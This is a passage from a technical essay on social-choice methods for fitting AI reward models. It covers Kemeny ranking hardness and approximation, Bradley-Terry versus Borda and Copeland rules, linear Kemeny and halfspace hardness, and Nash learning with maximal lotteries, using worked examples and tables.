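When even the best ranking has many disagreements, their algorithm uses a sampling method, which can miss the optimum by a small multiple of m². That error is small compared with the total number of disagreements. When the best ranking has few disagreements, the algorithm uses local search to place most responses near their optimal positions. It then cuts the list at a random point near the middle and treats each half in the same way. A few responses end up in the wrong half, but this adds little to the total disagreement, because local search could not improve their positions and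 so the comparisons for and against moving them must roughly balance.

With full rankings, only finding the exact optimum is NP-hard. A polynomial-time algorithm can get within any fixed percentage of the optimum, but nobody could run it. To get within 10% (λ = 10%), its running time includes a term 2^k, where k exceeds 10²²² even if one ignores the constants in the proof. Local search has no guarantee this strong, but it is the sensible choice for anyone who can't wait for an exact solver.

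The hard profiles for three annotators are especially easy to approximate. Every pair splits two to one, so a ranking's total distance is m(m − 1)/2 plus the number of majorities it contradicts, as Madarasi shows. A ranking and its reverse order every pair oppositely, so one of them contradicts at most half of the majorities. Taking the better of an arbitrary ranking and its reverse therefore gives a total distance at most 1.5 times the minimum, without any search.

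### When annotators never compare most pairs

Kenyon-Mathieu and Schudy's guarantee requires some minimum weight on every pair. Full rankings always meet this requirement, but pairwise comparisons may not. Comparing every pair among 1,000 responses takes 499,500 comparisons, and a developer may well pay for only 5,000. Chatbot Arena has enough votes for about 200 per pair if they were evenly spread, but it can't have any votes comparing two models that were never on the site at the same time.

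Counting each missing comparison as a tie, with half a vote on each side, lets the scheme apply but makes its guarantee too weak to be useful. Suppose annotators compare 5,000 of the 499,500 pairs once each. The 494,500 artificial ties add 247,250 to the total distance of every ranking. A ranking within 1% of the minimum can therefore contradict about 2,470 more of the real comparisons than the best ranking does, while a random order contradicts 2,500 on average.

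Without artificial ties, the task is to find a small feedback arc set in a general directed graph, where the best guarantee is much weaker. According to *Average Case Graph Searching in Non-Uniform Cost Models* (2026), it is still a factor that grows in proportion to log m × log log m. For m = 1,000 responses, this is about 13 with natural logarithms, before multiplying by an unspecified constant.

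Hardness results limit how much the guarantees can improve. Some of these results come from the *vertex cover* problem, which is to find the smallest set of points that touches every edge of a graph. We can turn this into a ranking problem by replacing each point with an arrow from an entrance to an exit and, for every edge between two points, adding arrows from each point's exit to the other's entrance. Every edge then creates a cycle through both of its points. Cutting a point's own arrow breaks all the cycles through that point, so the smallest feedback arc set is exactly the same size as the smallest vertex cover.

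Any limit on approximating vertex cover therefore applies to feedback arc sets too. Kenyon-Mathieu and Schudy cite a limit of about 1.36, meaning that approximation within any smaller factor is NP-hard. According to *A Randomized Rounding Approach for DAG Edge Deletion* (2025), Khot, Minzer and Safra raised the limit for vertex cover to √2 (about 1.41) in 2017.

A far stronger limit is that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any constant factor for feedback arc sets unless P equals NP. This used to depend on Subhash Khot's *Unique Games Conjecture*, which concerns networks where each point needs a label and the label at one end of a connection determines the only acceptable label at the other. The conjecture states that it is NP-hard to distinguish networks where almost all connections can be satisfied from those where almost none can. OpenAI proved it in 2026 and released the proof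 that October with a Lean certificate, as Aaronson (2026) describes in *The Mathocalypse*, so the limit no longer depends on an unproven conjecture about labeling.

Counting agreements instead of contradictions doesn't help. For any ranking, either it or its reverse agrees with at least half the comparisons, so the better of the two is within a factor of 2 of the best possible. Guruswami, Manokaran and Raghavendra showed that beating this factor by any constant is as hard as unique games. In the worst case, some ranking may agree with nearly all the comparisons while a fast program finds only rankings that agree with about half.

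Exponential-time algorithms can guarantee the quality of a ranking, but they are too slow to be useful here. The factor-2 algorithm of Bentert and colleagues takes roughly 1.73^m steps for m responses, or about 10²⁴ steps for 100 responses.

Real sparse data needn't be this bad. Every cycle lies within a set of responses that can all reach one another along the arrows, so a program can rank each such set separately. If annotators compare each response with only a few others and mostly agree, these sets may be tiny. *Tight Localizations of Feedback Sets* (Hecht, Gonciarz and Horvát, 2020) presents a method for large sparse graphs that stayed within a factor of 2 of the optimum in tests, though there is no proof that it always does. Sparse comparisons lack the theoretical guarantee that full rankings have, so a developer has to rely on tests like these.

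### Almost optimal, but with a different winner

A small error in total distance may be harmless if training uses the whole order. It matters more if only the top response is used, as in *best-of-n sampling*, where a developer generates many responses to a prompt and keeps one. Total distance gives first place no special weight, so a nearly optimal ranking can still have a different top response from the optimal one.

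The earlier example of two triangles that share the arrow from A to B shows this on a small scale. Fourteen annotators can produce its margins. The Kemeny rankings start with B and have a total distance of 37. Each of the other three responses can come first in a ranking with a total distance of 39, about 5% more.

In a long list, a ranking can put the wrong response first and still have close to the minimum number of pairwise disagreements with the annotators. Suppose three annotators split two to one on every pair of m responses. Moving any response to the top of a Kemeny ranking changes its order relative to at most m − 1 others and adds at most one disagreement for each. Since the minimum is at least m(m − 1)/2, the total rises by at most a fraction 2/m. This is about 3% for 64 responses and 0.2% for 1,000. For such a list of 200 or more responses, a guarantee of coming within 1% of the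 minimum therefore doesn't restrict which response wins, because even the one a Kemeny ranking puts last could be first.

An exact solver may not identify a single best response either, because several rankings can tie. Phung and Hamel give an example with eight items and four annotators that has eight Kemeny rankings. Six start with item 2 and two with item 3, because the annotators split two to two on that pair. Phung and Hamel's full method returns a ranking that starts with item 2, but the votes give no reason to prefer it to item 3. A developer who needs one response should check for such ties and break them by a rule chosen in advance.

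Some checks can identify the winner or narrow the candidates with little computation. If one response beats every other by majority, a program can find it directly from the margins, and the Kemeny rule always ranks it first. If there is no such response but the list splits into groups, the winner must come from the top group, so the program can ignore everything below. With 500 responses and a top group of 20, dynamic programming finds an exact winner in under a second.

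If the top group is too large for an exact solver, local search can at least find a winner whose average position in the annotators' rankings is no worse than the middle of the list. This holds once no single move improves the ranking, because moving the first response to the bottom then doesn't help either, so its margins over all the others must add up to zero or more. That is a weak guarantee for a method meant to pick the best of 500 responses. If several candidates remain, asking annotators to compare them again may be more useful than a longer search, since even the exact Kemeny winner can be wrong when annotators make mistakes.

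## One reward model fitted to all annotators' comparisons

Developers usually fit one reward model to all the annotators' comparisons, without first ranking the responses to each prompt. The loss they minimise determines how the model resolves disagreements. The standard Bradley-Terry loss follows the Borda count, which can differ from the Kemeny ranking on as few as three responses. A developer could fit the reward model to the Kemeny objective instead, but this is NP-hard in general, even if every prompt has only two responses.

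### Bradley-Terry scores follow the Borda count

Suppose that training can set a separate score for each response to a prompt, and that annotators compare every pair equally often. Let s(a, b) be the share of annotators who prefer a to b. The Bradley-Terry model predicts this share from the scores r(a) and r(b):

predicted share = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Halpern and colleagues give a short proof that the fitted scores rank the responses by *Borda score*, the average share of comparisons that a response wins. At the minimum of the loss, its derivative with respect to each score is zero, which gives

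sum over b of σ(r(a) − r(b)) = sum over b of s(a, b)

Each response's predicted wins therefore equal its actual wins. If we add half a win to both totals for the response against itself, predicted wins become the same increasing function of the score for every response, so a response with more wins must have a higher score. When annotators rank the whole list, sorting by wins gives the same order as sorting by average position.

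Suppose three annotators rank three responses A B C and two rank them B C A. Majorities prefer A to B, B to C and A to C, so the Kemeny ranking is A B C, and no search is needed to find it. It contradicts 4 of the annotators' pairwise comparisons, and B A C contradicts 5. But B wins seven of its ten comparisons, while A wins six and C wins two, so fitting with the Bradley-Terry loss puts B first. The fitted scores are 1.55 for B, 1.24 for A and 0 for C.

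| Comparison | Share of annotators | Bradley-Terry prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 42% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

The model ranks B above A, although most annotators prefer A to B, because B's unanimous win over C raises B's score. This isn't necessarily bad, since two annotators put A last and nobody puts B last. Halpern and colleagues note that the Borda count favours broadly acceptable responses over those that a narrower majority prefers.

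However, B wins only if the developer samples C. Without C, A would beat B by three votes to two. The result also depends on how often annotators compare each pair. If they compared A with B more than twice as often as each of the other pairs, A would have the highest score. The Kemeny rule puts A first in all these cases, because a majority prefers A to each of the others.

This dependence matters in practice because language models often produce several versions of the same answer. In the example, each extra copy of C would add three wins to A's count and five to B's. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove that standard Bradley-Terry training is sensitive to near-duplicates, even with a penalty on large scores. They propose giving less weight to responses with many close neighbours. In an experiment with AI annotators, adding near-duplicates changed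 the standard reward model much more than the weighted one.

In the ideal case, further training multiplies each response's original probability by e^(βr), up to a common factor, where r is the response's score and β sets how strongly training favours high scores. B's lead of 0.31 multiplies the odds of producing B rather than A by about 1.4 when β = 1 and by about 21 when β = 10.

### Majority labels give the Copeland rule

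If developers take a majority vote on each pair first, every comparison counts as a full win or a full loss, so the Borda score becomes the number of majority contests a response wins. Ranking by this number is the *Copeland rule*. (If the majorities form a ranking, the loss keeps falling as the scores move apart, so the fit needs a penalty on large scores.)

The next table compares the rules on this example and on the earlier seven-annotator example, which has two additional annotators, both of whom rank the responses C A B.

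| Rule | Five annotators | Seven annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Kemeny | A B C | A B C |
| Bradley-Terry on individual labels (Borda) | B A C | A B C |
| Bradley-Terry on majority labels (Copeland) | A B C | All tie |

With seven annotators, each response wins one majority contest and loses one, so all three receive the same score.

If each prompt has only two responses and training can set each response's score independently, all three rules rank the majority's choice first. Most preference datasets have only two responses per prompt, so the choice of rule matters for them only because a real reward model can't set every score independently.

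### Linear Kemeny counts misordered comparisons

A reward model has to calculate scores from features of a response, or it couldn't score new ones. The simplest version is linear. Each response a has a list of d numbers, its feature vector x(a), and training chooses d parameters θ. The score is

r(a) = θ₁x₁(a) + θ₂x₂(a) + … + θ_d x_d(a)

In practice, the features can come from a language model whose final layer the developer has removed.

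Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, define *linear Kemeny* as the rule that chooses θ to minimise the number of misordered comparisons:

sum over all ordered pairs (a, b) of n(a, b) × (1 if r(b) > r(a), otherwise 0)

Here n(a, b) is the number of annotators who prefer a to b. The scores must also form a strict ranking, because otherwise setting all the parameters to zero would give every response the same score and avoid every error. The objective is then the Kemeny objective, restricted to the rankings that a linear function can produce.

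The restriction can be severe. Nasipuri and colleagues give the example of three responses with a single feature, whose values are 0, 1 and 2. The scores rise with the feature if θ is positive and fall if θ is negative, so only two of the six rankings are possible, and the middle response can never come first.

Machine learning researchers call this way of counting errors *0-1 loss*. Bradley-Terry training replaces it with logistic loss, which also depends on the size of the score difference.

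| Preferred score minus rejected score | 0-1 loss | Logistic loss |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.64 |
| −0.1 | 1 | 0.74 |
| −3 | 1 | 3.05 |

Logistic loss is *convex* in the parameters of a linear model, so any local minimum is also a global one, and standard methods can find it. The 0-1 loss is flat except for jumps, because a small change in θ usually doesn't change which comparisons are misordered. Gradient descent, the usual training method, therefore has no slope to follow. Using logistic loss instead makes training practical but changes the objective. It penalises one comparison misordered by 3 about four times as much as one misordered by 0.1, while linear Kemeny counts them equally.

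### Why fitting is hard even with pairs

Ordinary Kemeny ranking is hard because majority preferences over a long list of items can contain cycles. Linear Kemeny can be hard even without cycles, because the same parameters must order the responses to every prompt.

Fitting the reward model is equivalent to the classic machine learning problem of finding a flat boundary that puts as many labeled points as possible on the correct side. A linear function ranks a above b exactly when θ · (x(a) − x(b)) is positive, so each comparison can be treated as a labeled point at x(a) − x(b). The region on one side of the boundary is called a *halfspace*.

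The equivalence also holds in the other direction. Given any set of labelled points, we can create one prompt per point, with two responses whose feature vectors differ by that point with a constant coordinate appended, so that the boundary needn't pass through the origin. A reward model orders a pair correctly when the boundary classifies the point correctly. Hardness results for halfspaces therefore apply to datasets with two responses per prompt and one annotator per pair, where ranking each prompt's responses separately is trivial.

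Even approximate solutions are hard to find. Feldman, Guruswami and colleagues (2010) proved in *Agnostic Learning of Monomials by Halfspaces is Hard* that, for any constant ε > 0, it is NP-hard to find a halfspace that classifies a fraction 1/2 + ε of the points correctly, even when some halfspace classifies 1 − ε of them correctly. With ε = 1%, even if some linear reward model orders 99% of the comparisons correctly, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee finding one that orders 51% correctly unless P equals NP. Guaranteeing 50% is trivial, because either θ or −θ achieves it. Complete rankings of a single list are much easier to approximate, since a polynomial-time algorithm can come within any fixed percentage of the smallest total distance.

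The difficulty of learning also depends on the type of error. Feldman and colleagues note that efficient algorithms can learn halfspaces when labels flip at random. Their hardness result applies when an adversary chooses which labels are wrong. Kemeny ranking is similarly tractable when annotators make random mistakes around a shared ranking, but not when they disagree arbitrarily. If annotators follow a Bradley-Terry model whose true scores are linear in the features, the developer doesn't need 0-1 loss, because logistic loss recovers the right parameters given enough suitable comparisons.

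Allowing a more flexible function doesn't necessarily help. *Hardness Results for Agnostically Learning Low-Degree Polynomial Threshold Functions* (2010) proves that it is NP-hard to find a quadratic boundary that is correct on slightly more than half the points, even if a flat boundary is correct on nearly all of them. Its similar result for polynomial boundaries of any fixed degree relies on the Unique Games Conjecture, which was still open in 2010.

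An algorithm that may return any kind of function is harder to rule out. *Complexity Theoretic Limitations on Learning Halfspaces* (2015) reports that there were no NP-hardness results for such algorithms at the time. It shows that these algorithms would also fail in the worst case if a problem about random logical formulas is hard.

### Few features, many features and neural networks

Linear Kemeny is tractable if the number of features is small and fixed. With two features, the ranking depends only on the direction of θ. As θ rotates, the ranking changes only when two responses swap places, which happens at two directions for each pair. So θ can produce at most m(m − 1) rankings of m responses, or 999,000 for 1,000 responses. A program can rotate θ through one full circle and update the number of misordered comparisons at each swap.

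The number of possible rankings grows quickly with the number of features. *An efficient, provably optimal algorithm for the 0-1 loss linear classification problem* (He and Little, 2023) gives an exact algorithm that takes time proportional to N^(D+1) for N points with D features. For 150 points and three features, it needs at most 1.2 seconds, while He and Little estimate that an earlier search method could take about 317 years. HelpSteer3-Preference has 40,476 comparisons. For that many points, the formula gives the following times at a billion steps per second, ignoring constants.

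| Features | Steps | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.6 × 10¹³ | 18 hours |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10¹⁸ | 85 years |
| 4 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 3.4 million years |

Real reward models have hundreds or thousands of features, so this method can't fit them.

But the problem can become easy again when there are enough features. Nasipuri and colleagues note that a linear function with d features can produce every ranking of up to d + 1 responses, unless their feature vectors are affinely dependent (for example, if three of them lie on a line). The developer can then find a Kemeny ranking for each prompt separately, and some θ will reproduce them all. With 768 features, this works for up to 769 responses across all prompts, far fewer than the roughly 81,000 in HelpSteer3-Preference. The problem remains hard when there are too many features to try every ranking but too few to fit every majority preference.

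Most reward models are neural networks, which can be flexible enough to fit nearly all of their training data. A network that orders every pair the way the majority does has minimised the number of misordered comparisons, whatever loss the developer used. When the data has two responses per prompt, a sufficiently flexible network trained in the ordinary way could therefore reach the Kemeny optimum without anyone solving an NP-hard problem. Reaching that optimum would not guarantee that the network scores new responses well.

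Training neural networks is also hard in the worst case. *Training Neural Networks is NP-Hard in Fixed Dimension* (2023) shows that training a network with one hidden layer is NP-hard for any fixed number of input features from two up, if the hidden layer can grow. According to *The Computational Complexity of ReLU Network Training Parameterized by Data Dimensionality* (2021), training is hard even for a single ReLU, which computes a linear function and replaces negative values with zero, if the number of features can grow. These theorems are about fitting target values, so they don't directly cover comparisons between responses.

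Developers train neural networks anyway, because gradient descent usually finds a good enough solution. NP-hardness alone is therefore a weak reason to reject the Kemeny objective for a neural reward model. A more practical obstacle is that the 0-1 loss has no slope for gradient descent to follow. A developer could replace the jump in the loss with a steep but smooth curve, but gradient descent would not be guaranteed to find the minimum.

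### Properties that linear Kemeny keeps and loses

Ge and colleagues test rules for linear reward models against four properties:

- *Pairwise majority consistency*: if the majorities form a ranking and a linear function can produce it, the rule returns that ranking.
- *Separability*: if two groups of annotators each lead to the same ranking, merging them does too (the consistency property from Young and Levenglick's theorem).
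- *Pareto optimality*: if every annotator prefers a to b, the rule ranks a above b.
- *Majority consistency*: if more than half the annotators put the same response first, the rule does too.

Linear Kemeny has the first two properties. A ranking that agrees with every majority misorders the fewest comparisons, so the rule picks it whenever it is available. Separability holds because the error counts of two groups add when the groups are merged.

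The ordinary Kemeny rule also has the other two properties, but linear Kemeny has neither. In Ge and colleagues' counterexample, six annotators rank 20 responses with seven features. All six prefer response 1 to response 2, which requires θ₁ > θ₂. The other 18 responses form six groups of three. For each group, five of the six annotators agree on the order, and these orders require θ₂ > θ₃, θ₃ > θ₄ and so on up to θ₇ > θ₁. No parameters can satisfy all seven conditions, because together they imply θ₁ > θ₁.

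The rule must violate one condition. Reversing a group of three affects three pairs, each with a majority of five to one, and adds 3 × (5 − 1) = 12 misordered comparisons. Reversing responses 1 and 2 affects one pair and adds only six. Linear Kemeny therefore ranks response 2 above response 1, although every annotator preferred response 1. Response 1 was also every annotator's first choice, so majority consistency fails too.

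Ge and colleagues show that if the rule must respect every unanimous preference, it no longer satisfies separability. They propose a different rule, *leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality* (LCPO), which fills the ranking from the top. Each position goes to the response with the most majority wins among those that a linear function can place there without reversing a unanimous preference.

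| Rule | Pairwise majority consistency | Separability | Pareto optimality | Majority consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Kemeny | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Linear Kemeny with unanimous preferences enforced | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| LCPO | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

LCPO runs in polynomial time, because each check is a linear program and m responses need about m² checks. Someone who cares more about unanimous preferences than about separability can therefore avoid the NP-hard problem. But LCPO assumes that a linear function could produce each annotator's ranking. Nasipuri and colleagues point out that if no linear function respects all the unanimous preferences, LCPO can't fill even the first position.

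### How Bradley-Terry training reverses unanimous preferences

Ge and colleagues also prove that Bradley-Terry training of a linear reward model can violate both Pareto optimality and pairwise majority consistency. The same is true of a wide range of other convex losses. (Nasipuri and colleagues note a wrong parameter value in the published proof, which is easy to correct.)

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) explain the failure with a small example in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*. Response A has features (1, 0), B has (0, 0) and C has (−0.01, 0.01). A single annotator scores responses with the parameters (0.5, 1), and so ranks A first, C second and B third. A Bradley-Terry model is then fitted to these preferences, with a parameter vector θ that must have length 1. Most of the loss comes from the two comparisons with A, where the features differ a lot, and the loss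 falls as θ turns towards (1, 0). The best θ is within half a degree of that direction. To rank C above B, θ would have to be more than 45 degrees from it, so the fitted model reverses this preference even though nobody disagrees with it.

Linear Kemeny would return the annotator's ranking here, because it counts a small reversal the same as a large one. Without the limit on length, Bradley-Terry training would also get the order right by making θ very large. But disagreement among several annotators has much the same effect as the limit, because a large θ produces confident predictions that some of them contradict, which increases the training loss.

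More expressive reward models can still contradict a preference that all annotators share. Hollender and Kraiczy prove this for rewards that are polynomials of any fixed degree d, using three annotators and d(d + 1) + 2 responses, which is eight responses for a quadratic reward. They prove a similar result for neural networks with one hidden layer of fixed width and bounded parameters, and conjecture that it extends to deeper networks.

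They also found that changing the data can restore Pareto optimality for linear rewards. Pareto optimality holds if at least two annotators have different tendencies and the differences between compared responses all have the same length and point in all directions equally often. A developer can equalise the lengths by rescaling, but covering all directions evenly may require new comparisons.

Pairwise majority consistency can fail even with such data, though Hollender and Kraiczy question whether the property is desirable. If 51% of annotators favour one set of priorities and 49% favour another, the property requires the reward model to follow the larger group completely, and a shift of two percentage points would reverse the result. A developer might prefer a compromise, which is also a reason to hesitate about using linear Kemeny.

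### Linear programs for fitting the majorities

Nasipuri and colleagues tried to enforce the majorities more directly. Their method first removes a feedback arc set from the majority graph, keeping every unanimous preference, so that the remaining preferences contain no cycles. It then uses a linear program to find a linear reward plus a separate correction for each response. The corrected scores must satisfy every remaining preference by a small margin, and the program minimizes the total correction.

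The corrections are useless for new responses, so only the linear part can serve as a reward model. Nasipuri and colleagues therefore add a penalty for each preference that the linear part violates. Counting violations exactly requires an integer program. That program is close to linear Kemeny, except that it ignores the size of each majority. They instead penalize the amount by which each preference falls short of the margin. This penalty, called *hinge loss*, is another convex substitute for 0-1 loss, and it makes the problem a linear program again.

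They tested the method on the Habermas Machine data. Each trial used 500 of the small elections, with 2,000 statements and 768 features.

| Method | All remaining preferences violated | Unanimous preferences violated | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest corrections | 1.59% | 0.65% | 309 s |
| Smallest corrections, with penalty for violations | 1.39% | 0.44% | 722 s |
| Linear Bradley-Terry | 17.51% | 2.24% | 2,979 s |

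The linear programs were faster and violated far fewer preferences. These figures come from the elections used for fitting, so they don't show which method would rank new statements better. The comparison also favours the linear programs because they are designed to satisfy majorities, while Bradley-Terry training is designed to predict individual choices. Still, the results suggest that a developer can follow most majorities in a dataset of this size without solving an NP-hard problem exactly.

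### Nash learning keeps the cycles

Every reward model turns preferences into a single order, so it has to break any cycle. Dong and colleagues give an example with three responses, in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each with two thirds of the votes. Bradley-Terry scores could match these shares only if each response scored ln 2 higher than the one it beats. A would then have to score 3 ln 2 higher than itself, which is impossible.

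One way to avoid this is to choose a probability for each response instead of a ranking. Let M(a, b) be the majority margin of a over b. A *maximal lottery* is a set of probabilities p that does at least as well as any single response on average:

sum over a of p(a) × M(a, b) ≥ 0 for every response b

In the example with seven annotators, A beats B and B beats C by margins of 3, and C beats A by a margin of 1. The maximal lottery picks A with probability 3/7, B with 1/7 and C with 3/7. Its expected margin against A, for instance, is zero, because B loses to A by 3 with probability 1/7 and C beats A by 1 with probability 3/7. The Kemeny ranking puts C last, but the lottery picks C as often as A. In the example with five annotators, where a majority prefers A to each of the others, the lottery always picks A.

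A maximal lottery always exists, and for a finite list of responses a linear program can find one. With m responses, the program has about m variables and m constraints, so even 1,000 responses are manageable. This is compatible with the NP-hardness of Kemeny ranking because a lottery doesn't have to rank all the responses. Adding exact copies of a response doesn't change the probabilities of the other responses, although Halpern and colleagues warn that adding near-copies can.

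*Nash learning from human feedback* applies the same idea to a language model. It replaces the reward model with a preference model, which takes two responses and predicts the share of annotators who would prefer the first. The goal of training is a language model whose responses are preferred, on average, at least half the time to those of any other model. There is no finite list of possible responses, so a developer can't use the linear program and instead trains the model against versions of itself.

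Halpern and colleagues describe a theoretical advantage of Nash learning over Bradley-Terry training. Suppose each response benefits each annotator by some amount between 0 and 1, and annotators choose between responses according to a Bradley-Terry model, where η measures how strongly their choices depend on the difference in benefit. For large η, the average benefit under Bradley-Terry training can fall short of the best possible by a factor of about η or more. The worst case for Nash learning is a factor of about η/2, and no method has a better worst case if each annotator contributes only one comparison.

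Nash learning doesn't produce a score for each response, so it can't directly replace a reward model in a pipeline that needs scores. A model trained with it may also give different users different answers to the same question when a cycle leaves no response that a majority prefers to each of the others.
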